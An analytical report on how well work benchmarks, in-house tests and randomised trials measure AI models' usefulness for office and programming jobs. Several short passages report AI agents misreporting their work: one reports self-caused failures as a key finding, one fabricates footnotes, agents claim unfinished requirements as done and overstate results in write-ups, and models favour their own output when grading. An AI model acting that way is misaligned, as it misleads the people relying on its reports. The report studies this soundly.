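In all four benchmarks, the model gets one assignment and works on it alone. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) instead gives it a nine-hour workday in a simulated company. There are 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The model handles routine requests while it works on a project that involves several departments. Only the colleagues can do some parts of the project, so the model has to get them to do those parts. New events during the day change what is most urgent.

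A program checks the outcome, and the model passes a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing the rules prohibit. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Of the 18 models tested, 13 passed fewer than 20%.

These gaps are huge compared with those on most leaderboards, and the passing rule may be partly responsible. If a day has $n$ duties and the model carries out each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes the day with probability

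$$P = p^n$$

If a day has 20 duties, a model that gets 98% of duties right would get all 20 right on 67% of days, and one that gets 92% right would do so on 19%. The weaker model would score far lower on this measure, though a supervisor who caught its mistakes might find it nearly as useful. The stricter measure is the right one if nobody catches the mistakes.

The test also covers a small number of days. Fable 5.2 passed 39 and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31. Each score has a standard error of more than six points, so some of the 14-point lead could be luck. The gap between Fable 5.2 and the 13 weakest models is far too large to be luck.

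### Why do the scores differ so much?

The table gives the best scores on all five benchmarks. The February 2026 figures come from Brand and Burnham, and the others from the organisations or researchers behind each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Earlier best | Latest best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Wins and ties against a professional | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
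| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025), 4% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Answers checked against a rubric | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026, version 1.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with full marks, all tiers | – | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| ORGWorld | Days with every duty done and no rule broken | – | 69.6% (December 2026) |

Part of the spread arises because the models in the last column are up to ten months apart. But the scores differ just as much for a single model. In October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

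Task length explains only some of the variation in scores. APEX-Agents tasks take people about two hours and GDPval tasks about seven, yet in February the best score on APEX-Agents was less than half the best score on GDPval. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the Remote Labor Index, found that success on that test did not fall as projects got longer. Models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours.

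The form of the output probably matters more. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear in a web viewer. This excludes most back-end programming and favours design, animation and 3D work. Models are generally weaker at images than at text, and they have trouble checking what they have made. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail.

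Visual problems also lowered models' scores on GDPval. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Prompting it to inspect its pages as images eliminated the squares, cut the share of faulty PowerPoint files to 64%, and raised the win rate by five points. An architect's office therefore has good reason to take the Remote Labor Index seriously, though a law firm can mostly ignore it.

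A different harness can also change the result, as that prompt did. The first models tested on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. Brand and Burnham report that the evaluators later extended the time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. For the July 2026 results, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

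This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise from 4% to 15.8% is due to better models. They must account for a good part of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in nearly the same set-up as Fable 5. (The 16.1% that The Decoder reported for Fable 5 was an earlier figure, from the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model.) On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that scores varied about three times as much with the choice of model as with the choice among well-built harnesses. The harness therefore matters, but changing it is unlikely to raise a score from 4% to 74%.

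The grading standard can make that much difference. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, the best agent got full marks on 38.1% of tasks but averaged 64.7% with partial credit. The gap is much larger in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), where a model has to find out what a piece of software should do by asking simulated colleagues, then write it. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments, and either figure could have been reported as the main result.

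Results also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its approval rate for older models roughly matched that of the human evaluators. It then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people had approved 6.3% and 8.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which AI agents still do badly. The model judge nevertheless ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it was useful for choosing between models even though it greatly overstated how much work the newer ones could do.

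APEX-Agents also uses a model as the judge, but its rubrics mostly list facts, and Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable. Checking whether an answer contains the right number is much easier than judging an animation.

Finally, the designers decided how hard to make the tasks. GDPval's reviewers filtered out requests that looked trivial, and APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how far this had moved the tasks from ordinary work. If the designers picked tasks because models failed at them, a score of 30% reflects that choice more than how much of a consultant's week a model could take over.

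### What the disagreement means for ranking and trend

Models that score well on academic benchmarks mostly score well on work benchmarks too, so a buyer doesn't need work benchmarks to find out which models are strong in general. They are more helpful when a firm's work closely resembles the tasks in one of them. For example, evaluators ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' own coding agents on two work benchmarks. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, a gap too large to be chance. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Fable 5 scored 22.0%, a gap too small to separate them on 152 tasks. A design studio, whose work resembles the Remote Labor Index projects, therefore had a strong reason to prefer Fable 5, while a firm whose work looked more like Agents' Last Exam would have done better to compare prices.

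The most expensive model doesn't always come first on newer leaderboards. In September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on APEX-Agents with 75.5%, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 73.5% and Fable 5.1 with 68.6%. The margins of error are nearly five points, so the order of the first two is weak evidence that Sonnet is better.

The trends are harder to interpret. The score on APEX-Agents rose from 30% to 75.5% in seven months, but Mercor moved to version 1.1 of the tasks in between. The two figures are comparable only if the tasks, rubrics and harness stayed equally demanding, so the 45-point rise is not a reliable measure of how much the models improved. All 480 original tasks were also public, which makes contamination more likely. Public exposure may also have raised scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where five models scored between 83% and 89% on the public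 version but between 47% and 73% on Mercor's extended version. The new questions may be harder, but that alone would not obviously explain why some models lost 14 points and others almost 40.

GDPval has a milder problem because about 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model had to forecast this when the task was written, but can now look up what happened. Some of these tasks may therefore be easier for newer models than they were for older models.

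### What does a tie with a professional tell an employer?

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had fewer wins (50%) but more ties (21%), for a total of 71%. Brand and Burnham prefer the total, because some tasks leave little room to do better than a competent professional. One task is to write an email answering a question about a government savings plan. If both emails are correct and clear, a tie is the best result the model can get, and the employer loses nothing by using the model's email.

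A tie therefore means that someone who knows the job looked at both pieces of work, usually for more than an hour, and saw no reason to prefer the professional's. None of the academic benchmarks has a standard this demanding. But it only compares the AI's work with one professional's, so if both overlooked a clause in the client's request, the two versions can tie and both be unusable.

Nor does a tie show that an employer could have used the model's work unchecked. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task over if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

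$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the time to review its work, $H$ the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and $w$ the probability that the model's work is good enough. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and had a $w$ of 39%, which gives about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. A model with a $w$ below about 28% would cost more time than it saved. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, did.

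With the same review and running times, GPT-5.2 Pro would cut the average time per task to about 275 minutes if only its wins were good enough, and to about 219, nearly an hour less, if its ties were too. The professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing if the model never lost.

This calculation is too pessimistic in treating every loss as wasted. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated roughly half as acceptable but worse than the professional's work, and they preferred the model's version in 23% of cases. They rated about 29% as unfit for use, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If GPT-5.2 Pro's losses were divided in the same way, seven or eight of every 100 pieces of work would be unfit for use, including about one that would be catastrophic. A firm that sends its work straight to customers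 should care more about that one piece than about the 14 ties. Newer models may fail less badly, but a win rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are.

A tie also depends on how detailed the instructions are. GDPval tasks explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out much of this guidance, GPT-5 did worse. Most managers' requests are probably more like the short version. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the long version.

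### Help with tasks or automation of jobs?

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would show that AI can do whole jobs. In all three, the model receives a complete assignment and hands in one result, without talking to the client to find out what they really want or having to consider company policy or strategy. Brand and Burnham compare the benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow part of what programmers do.

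The first half of this judgement is an expectation based on how closely the tasks resemble useful work, made without data on what the same models produced inside firms. That resemblance is a good argument for the general trend, but it can't show how much a ten-point gain on GDPval is worth to an employer.

There is better evidence for the second half, though missing context is only part of the problem. In Xuan's software assignments, giving two of the models all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests they passed by about 16 percentage points but did not increase the number of assignments they completed. Claude Opus 5.5 put its first question to the right colleague in 93% of cases, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Xuan also found, without attributing this to one model, that agents did not return to deferred questions and that 31% of the requirements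 they reported as finished failed their tests. Agents that work this way would need supervision even with perfect instructions.

ORGWorld's results, which came ten months after the review, suggest that this is changing. Fable 5.2 passed most of its days in a test that includes colleagues, company rules and shifting priorities, which Brand and Burnham had found missing. But Wong's team had checked that every day could be completed, and real employers can't guarantee that. The pass rate also covers only single days. If the days were independent, a model that passes 69.6% of them would get through a five-day week without a serious lapse about one week in six. Many human employees also miss a duty sometimes, but they can usually remember and correct it the next morning.

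Brand and Burnham expect the near future to resemble what has already happened to programmers, who spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results. GDPval's figures suggest that with a model whose work was always good enough, a task that used to take a professional almost seven hours would take less than two, nearly all of it spent checking.

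## What happens when an organisation tests models on its own work?

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, and none did any task well enough for Epoch to hand it over. Because the tasks in such a test are the organisation's own work, the result bears directly on how much of that work a model could take over. The drawbacks are a small sample, a lot of staff time and results that may not hold elsewhere.

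### From one researcher's job to eleven tasks

The October test grew out of an experiment described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three pieces of his own work and judged each by whether he would use the result. None passed. One agent rebuilt the website of an economic model with more than forty parameters, but the new version's forecasts differed widely from the original's. The first draft of an article about a forecasting survey left out some of the survey's questions. A browser agent copying a finished article into the newsletter's publishing system made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers.

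*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on the larger test, which Epoch calls the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

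Epoch graded the results with rubrics that list what it would expect of an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If an employee had handed in any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse where the work needed judgement. One task included a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put too much into its chart for readers to follow, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart for the same task.

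Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can do it acceptably at the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This makes the 65% harder to interpret. If Epoch drops every task that models have mastered, the test will always show them falling short, even as Epoch hands more of its work to them. Keeping the chart task would have raised Fable 5.1's average by about three points, assuming full marks on it and equal weight for every task. Comparisons of scores over time should therefore count the dropped tasks too.

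Hong ran the test again in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. An organisation that normally hires contractors for such work should judge models by the contractor standard, and could start delegating to them before any model is as good as its staff. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an office that let models grade themselves would probably have got a more flattering result.

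### Could the capability index have predicted this?

Epoch's capability index was a poor guide to which of the leading models would do best at Epoch's own work. In October, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166. Stewart reports that the probability that Astra is the more capable model is 99% by Epoch's updated method, yet the two roughly tied on the office tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 nearly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the office tasks.

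The index was not much better at predicting improvement. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Fable's index rose by eight points and its office score by 17. OpenAI's model also gained several index points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its office score stayed at 65%. (This comparison assumes that the tasks and the grading were equally demanding both times.)

Some of this may be luck, because there were only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{11} \approx 7.5$ points. A 17-point gap would then just about stand out from chance, and October's tie would be compatible with a real lead of almost 15 points for either model. Larger differences in ability did show up at the office, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and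 run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. On the cybersecurity version of the index, the best of them are six to seven months behind the leaders.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the work

A model that meets 65% of the points on a rubric may not save an organisation any time. For example, one model might do 65 out of 100 tasks perfectly and fail every point on the other 35, while another meets 65% of the points on every task. Both average 65%, but the organisation can use 65 pieces of the first model's work as they are and none of the second's. The top models in Epoch's test were closer to the second, since they averaged 65% without completing a single task.

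Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of rubric points of any model, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. The benchmark's overall ranking also includes separate comparisons of the quality of analysis and presentation, so even a full rubric score would leave out part of what a client pays for.

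The points on a rubric also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues observe that models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. If models mostly meet the easy points, completing the remaining 35% will take a person more than 35% of the time needed for the whole task.

Some points also matter far more than others. A rubric for the pilot experiment might give one point each for choosing suitable models, running them, plotting the results, writing clearly and drawing a valid conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's report could have earned every point except the last and still been worse than no report, because a colleague might have believed its conclusion.

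### When does delegating save time?

OpenAI's time calculation for GDPval also gives a break-even success rate for delegating a task. Let $a$ be the time for writing the prompt (the model's running time doesn't count, because the employee can do something else meanwhile), $c$ the time for checking, $H$ the time to do the task by hand, and $p$ the probability that the model's work is acceptable. If the employee redoes every failed task, delegating saves time on average if

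$$a + c + (1-p)H < H, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{a+c}{H}$$

For a task that takes an hour by hand and five minutes to prompt, the results are:

| Time to check | Break-even success rate | Average time at 50% success | Average time at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1/3 | 50 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 3/4 | 75 minutes | 51 minutes |

A model that succeeds half the time saves ten minutes if checking is quick and wastes fifteen if it is slow. No benchmark score includes the checking time, which depends on the kind of work and on who checks it. A designer can reject a cluttered chart at a glance, but someone would have to open the raw results of the pilot experiment to catch its mistake, and notice that many answers were missing because the budget had run out. Epoch could therefore sensibly delegate charts to a model with a modest success rate, but experiments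 only to a model with a high one.

The success rate on Epoch's 11 tasks was zero, which is below both thresholds. The true rate was probably too low as well. A model with a true success rate of 24% would fail all 11 tasks about one time in twenty ($0.76^{11} \approx 0.05$), so the true rate is unlikely to be much higher than that, and even 24% is below the one-third success rate that the fast checker needs. This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of Epoch's work, which they were not.

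Employees can often repair a bad result instead of redoing the whole task. If a repair takes 30 minutes, the break-even rate with slow checking falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With quick checking, the task is worth delegating even if every result needs repair (5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes). But people can't always tell in advance whether a repair will work. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article over two rounds, and the revised version still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. By then he had spent time on prompting, feedback and reading, and he still had the whole article to write.

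A second attempt is a new delegation with its own break-even rate. The model is probably less likely to succeed than it was the first time, because it has already failed the task.

The formula also assumes that the employee catches every bad result. Suppose the model succeeds half the time, checking takes 15 minutes, and one bad result in ten slips through and costs five hours to put right later. The average time is then

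$$5 + 15 + 0.5\,(0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 300) = 62 \text{ minutes}$$

so a saving of ten minutes has become a loss of two.

An employee checking a model's work can't safely save time by reading the model's own summary instead. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and their best result achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, but the agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

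### Do the results carry over to other organisations?

Epoch is one research group, and much of its work is about AI itself, so its ranking of models may not apply to an insurer or a hospital. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in the same month, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance.

Programmers have published the closest counterparts to Epoch's test, and their results differ widely. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks like those done by users of Ruby on Rails, a free toolkit for building websites. In September, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that in the same month the same model succeeded in only 38.8% of runs on ten tasks from companies' private code.

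One of the ten tasks gives an idea of why. An invoicing service has stopped charging tax, and the model has to fix it. Some of the businesses that use the service set their own tax rate, some need an outside tax authority to calculate the tax on each invoice from the buyer's address, and some charge no tax at all. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. The model has to work out these rules from the code and the connected services, and a fix that handles only three of these four cases would still send out wrong invoices. Another company could not use either the 92% or the 38.8% figure to predict results on its own code.

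On the Rails tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each solved 58 of 63 runs, so accuracy didn't decide which model to buy. The 63 runs cost $120 with Opus 5 and $75 with Fable 5.1, and the median run took 9.7 minutes with Opus 5 and 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1. A firm that tests models on its own tasks gets these cost and time figures at no extra expense, and they may settle the choice when success rates are too close to do so.

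Epoch's rule of one attempt without help suits the question of whether a model can replace someone, but it underrates a model that works with a person who can spot its mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the model to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. Mollick had to point out both problems, but the model made each correction in minutes, and he thinks the final website would have taken people months. Under Epoch's rule, he would have judged only the first version. His tests are informal, and he chose the tasks himself, but his experience was much better than Ho's with an older model nine months earlier.

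### How to run a trial

An insurance office that wants to know whether a model can handle its correspondence could list every letter its staff finished in the past three months and draw tasks from the list at random. Managers who choose examples from memory will tend to pick the interesting ones. Ho deliberately picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI, which is a good way to find a model's limits but can't show what share of the work the model could do.

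Using finished work has two other advantages. The office already has a human version of each letter, and recent letters are unlikely to be in any model's training data. This kind of contamination can affect even a custom-made test. When Epoch repeated the training-technique experiment with two newer models, the technique they were supposed to discover was already in their training data.

The office should decide what counts as acceptable before anyone sees the models' letters, because graders who have read a few weak ones may lower their standards. A rubric helps explain why a letter failed, but the main result should be the share of letters that a supervisor would send without changes, since that is the $p$ in the formula. The models should get the files, instructions and software they would have in daily use.

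Supervisors should then grade a mix of letters by the models and by staff, without knowing which are which. Someone has to remove signatures and make the layouts match first. The staff's letters provide a baseline, which matters because people's work doesn't always pass either, as METR found with human-written patches. If the insurance supervisors pass 80% of their colleagues' letters and 70% of a model's, the model is ten points behind the staff, although it is thirty points short of a perfect score. Some employees' first drafts might also fall short of Epoch's 100% standard. The office could use a model as an additional grader, but only after checking its verdicts against the supervisors' on a sample of letters by both models and staff.

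The staff also need to record how long they spend on prompting, checking and correcting. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A firm could use the same design to decide whether a newer model is worth a higher price, because it measures the hours that the firm pays for. One programming task is not enough to predict the speed-up on other work.

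### How many tasks are enough?

The pass rate in a trial has the same kind of standard error as a benchmark score, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. At a pass rate of 70%, the margin is ±13 points with 50 randomly chosen tasks and ±6 with 200. Whether 50 tasks are enough depends on how close the model is to breaking even. With the quick check from the table, a 70% pass rate means an average of 38 minutes per task, with a range of 30 to 46. The whole range is well below the break-even point of an hour, so the office can go ahead. With the slow check, the average is 63 minutes and the range is 55 to 71, so the trial hasn't shown whether delegating saves time. Even 200 tasks would leave a range of 59 to 67. The office would do better to look for a faster way of checking than to run more tests, since the model would at best save a minute per task.

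Choosing between two models takes more tasks than most firms would guess. Suppose one model passes 70% of tasks, the other passes 60%, and their results differ on 30% of tasks. If both models do the same tasks, the firm needs about 110 tasks to distinguish the ten-point lead from chance. If the models do different tasks, it needs about 170 per model. A firm with only 50 tasks can detect a lead of 17 points, but it should treat anything much smaller as a tie and buy the cheaper model.

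Repeating a task adds less information than testing a new one, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. Specific Labs ran its ten tasks eight times each, for 80 results per model. If those results came from 80 separate tasks, Fable 5.1's score of 38.8% would have a margin of error of ±11 points. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, the 80 runs give as much information as about 18 separate tasks ($80/(1 + 7 \times 0.5)$), and the margin is ±23 points. Fable 5.1 finished five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in that test, a difference of four runs.

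## Do more capable models make workers more productive?

More capable models seem to make workers faster, but few experiments have compared models, and in one with over 500 professionals, more capable models did not improve the quality of people's work. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign AI systems to workers by chance, so differences in outcome come from the system or from luck. Most trials give some workers an AI system and others none. These trials show whether AI helps, but forecasting whether next year's higher-scoring models will help more requires trials that compare models.

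Two well-known early studies did not compare models of different capability. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant in stages rather than at random. Productivity rose by about 15%, mostly among novices. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) summarizes the other study, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants and found double-digit gains on some common consulting tasks and none on others. Merali also mentions a 40% gain on writing tasks with a model that had about ten times the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) of the support agents' assistant. Answering customers and writing short documents are different jobs, so the difference between the 15% and 40% gains does not show that more capable models help workers more.

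### Thirteen models for translators

Merali therefore gave different models to people doing the same job. He recruited 300 professional translators through the online marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr to translate English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either with one of 13 models or again without help. The texts were a paragraph long and included a summary of research on drug prices and a passage of fiction. Three other professionals graded each translation out of seven, and the translator earned a $2 bonus if the grades averaged six or more.

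When translators had a model, their average time fell from ten minutes to just under seven. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, they finished 12.3% faster and their grades were a quarter of a point higher. (Merali's alternative calculation, based on proportional changes in time, gives a time saving of about 9%.) Slower workers gained most. Translators who had taken longer than the median on the first text saved 21% in time for each tenfold increase in compute, and the others saved about 5%.

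This is fairly good evidence that better models help more, because the comparison includes only people who had a model. By Merali's figures, a link this strong would arise by chance alone about once in a thousand trials. The true probability is probably higher, since he mentions no adjustment in his tables for each translator doing five tasks with the same model.

### Thirteen models for office workers

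A year later, Merali (2025) ran a larger trial, described in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. He turned away about 90% of applicants, and nearly half of those he kept had at least five years' experience. Each participant used one of 13 models or no model, on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average.

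In one task, a junior analyst has written a report for a client who may open a textile factory in Greece. Several of its figures don't match the two International Monetary Fund documents it is based on, so a manager has to rewrite it and give the analyst feedback. An acceptable result earned $15, and a good one, graded at least five out of seven, earned $30.

Access to any model raised the average grade by 0.6 points. Merali also reports an 81% rise in base earnings per minute, which is easy to misread because he appears to divide the gain by the regression's baseline for a single profession and task. The raw averages rose by 50%, from $0.98 a minute without AI to $1.47 with it. Average time fell by only about two minutes out of 27, which could be due to chance.

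Average earnings per minute can rise while the average time per task hardly changes, because very quick workers have a large effect on the earnings average. If two people each take 25 minutes on a $15 task, they average $0.60 a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 40, they average $0.94, but their total time is the same, so an employer who pays by the hour would save nothing.

The benefit also depended on the kind of task. On analysis and writing, access to a model added $1.58 a minute to total earnings, bonuses included. On tasks that needed several tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, access added $0.34 a minute. Participants had a plain chat window, and the model could not work directly in the spreadsheet, so the second figure is a poor guide to what current agents would add.

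The main trend result is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a strict threshold for new causal claims, under which luck alone should produce such a result less than once in 200 trials. On Merali's figures, the translators' result meets this threshold, but the 8% result does not, because luck alone would produce it about once in 25 trials.

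A more serious problem is that the calculation counts workers who had no AI as users of a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model cut a 25-minute task to 23 minutes, a line through the unaided workers at month zero and the AI users at later months would still slope downwards, even though newer models were no better than older ones. Among AI users alone, ten times the compute went with a 6% reduction in time, with a range from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase. The 8% is therefore weak evidence that newer models save more time than older ones. Merali's projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade compounds this rate over several years, so it has the same weakness.

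### Better models, same reports

Merali also collected unaided answers from 11 models on the analysis and writing tasks and had experts grade them by the same standard as the participants' work.

| Grade out of 7 | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 3.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |

Using models with ten times the compute raised the grades for work the models did alone by half a point, but did not raise the grades for work people did with them. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

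Most benchmarks, including GDPval, measure only what the models produce alone. In this trial, the staff's reports would have stayed the same when such a score rose, though a manager would have expected them to improve. The manager also could not have used the score to tell which model would help the staff write the best reports. The score would have been a good guide only for a firm that sent out the models' drafts unedited.

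The same data show the problem with month zero. Quality on these tasks appears to rise by almost 0.4 points for each year of model progress when Merali includes the unaided workers, but it doesn't rise with compute among AI users alone.

The unaided grades come from only 109 answers, about ten per model. Still, the difference between the two trends is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. Participants had little reason to do more, since they were paid no more for a grade of seven than for a five. Employees whose names are on a report might take more care. The translators' grades did rise with compute, perhaps because a translator can use a good draft almost as it stands. These office tasks were also self-contained, and a person would have more to add in the merger example, where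 an employee has to find the facts in several places.

Both trials used short tasks and participants recruited online. They measured model progress by compute or release date, so they can't show how much time a ten-point gain on a benchmark saves.

### Productivity and benchmark scores

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, did compare productivity with benchmark scores. It randomly assigned 243 people, about 80% of them computer science students, to work with one of seven models or without one. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. The models ranged from CodeLlama-7b, a small model that anyone can download, to GPT-4o, and their scores on coding benchmarks differed clearly. Some models completed code as the participant typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

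People were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, mainly because they saved time, and this was true for both kinds of help. But the gaps in productivity were not proportional to the gaps in scores, so a buyer could have used the scores to choose a model but not to estimate how much time it would save. Some of the tasks came from HumanEval, which is itself a coding benchmark, so the trial was more likely to agree with benchmarks than a trial on a firm's own code would be. The models tested are also long out of date.

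Participants' preferences were a poorer guide to productivity than the benchmarks. People's acceptance rates for a model's suggestions were related to how helpful they thought it was, but not to how much they got done. A firm that lets its staff vote on a model may therefore choose one that is pleasant to use but doesn't make them any faster.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's first trial with programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from public software projects, which the developers had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7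 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of almost 40%. Tasks on which the developers could use AI took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6), which suggests that they misjudged the effect of AI rather than being bad at estimating in general.

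Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI slowed developers down most on the tasks they knew best.

Becker and colleagues take the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest, which fits with the finding that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. But the slowdown also reflects how good these developers were without AI. The same models might have sped up a newcomer to the project, just as the support assistant mostly helped novices. A benchmark score measures only the model, so it can't show how much a particular employee will gain from using it.

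The trial covered only the models of early 2025, so METR began another in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time the returning developers took by 18%, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much faster.

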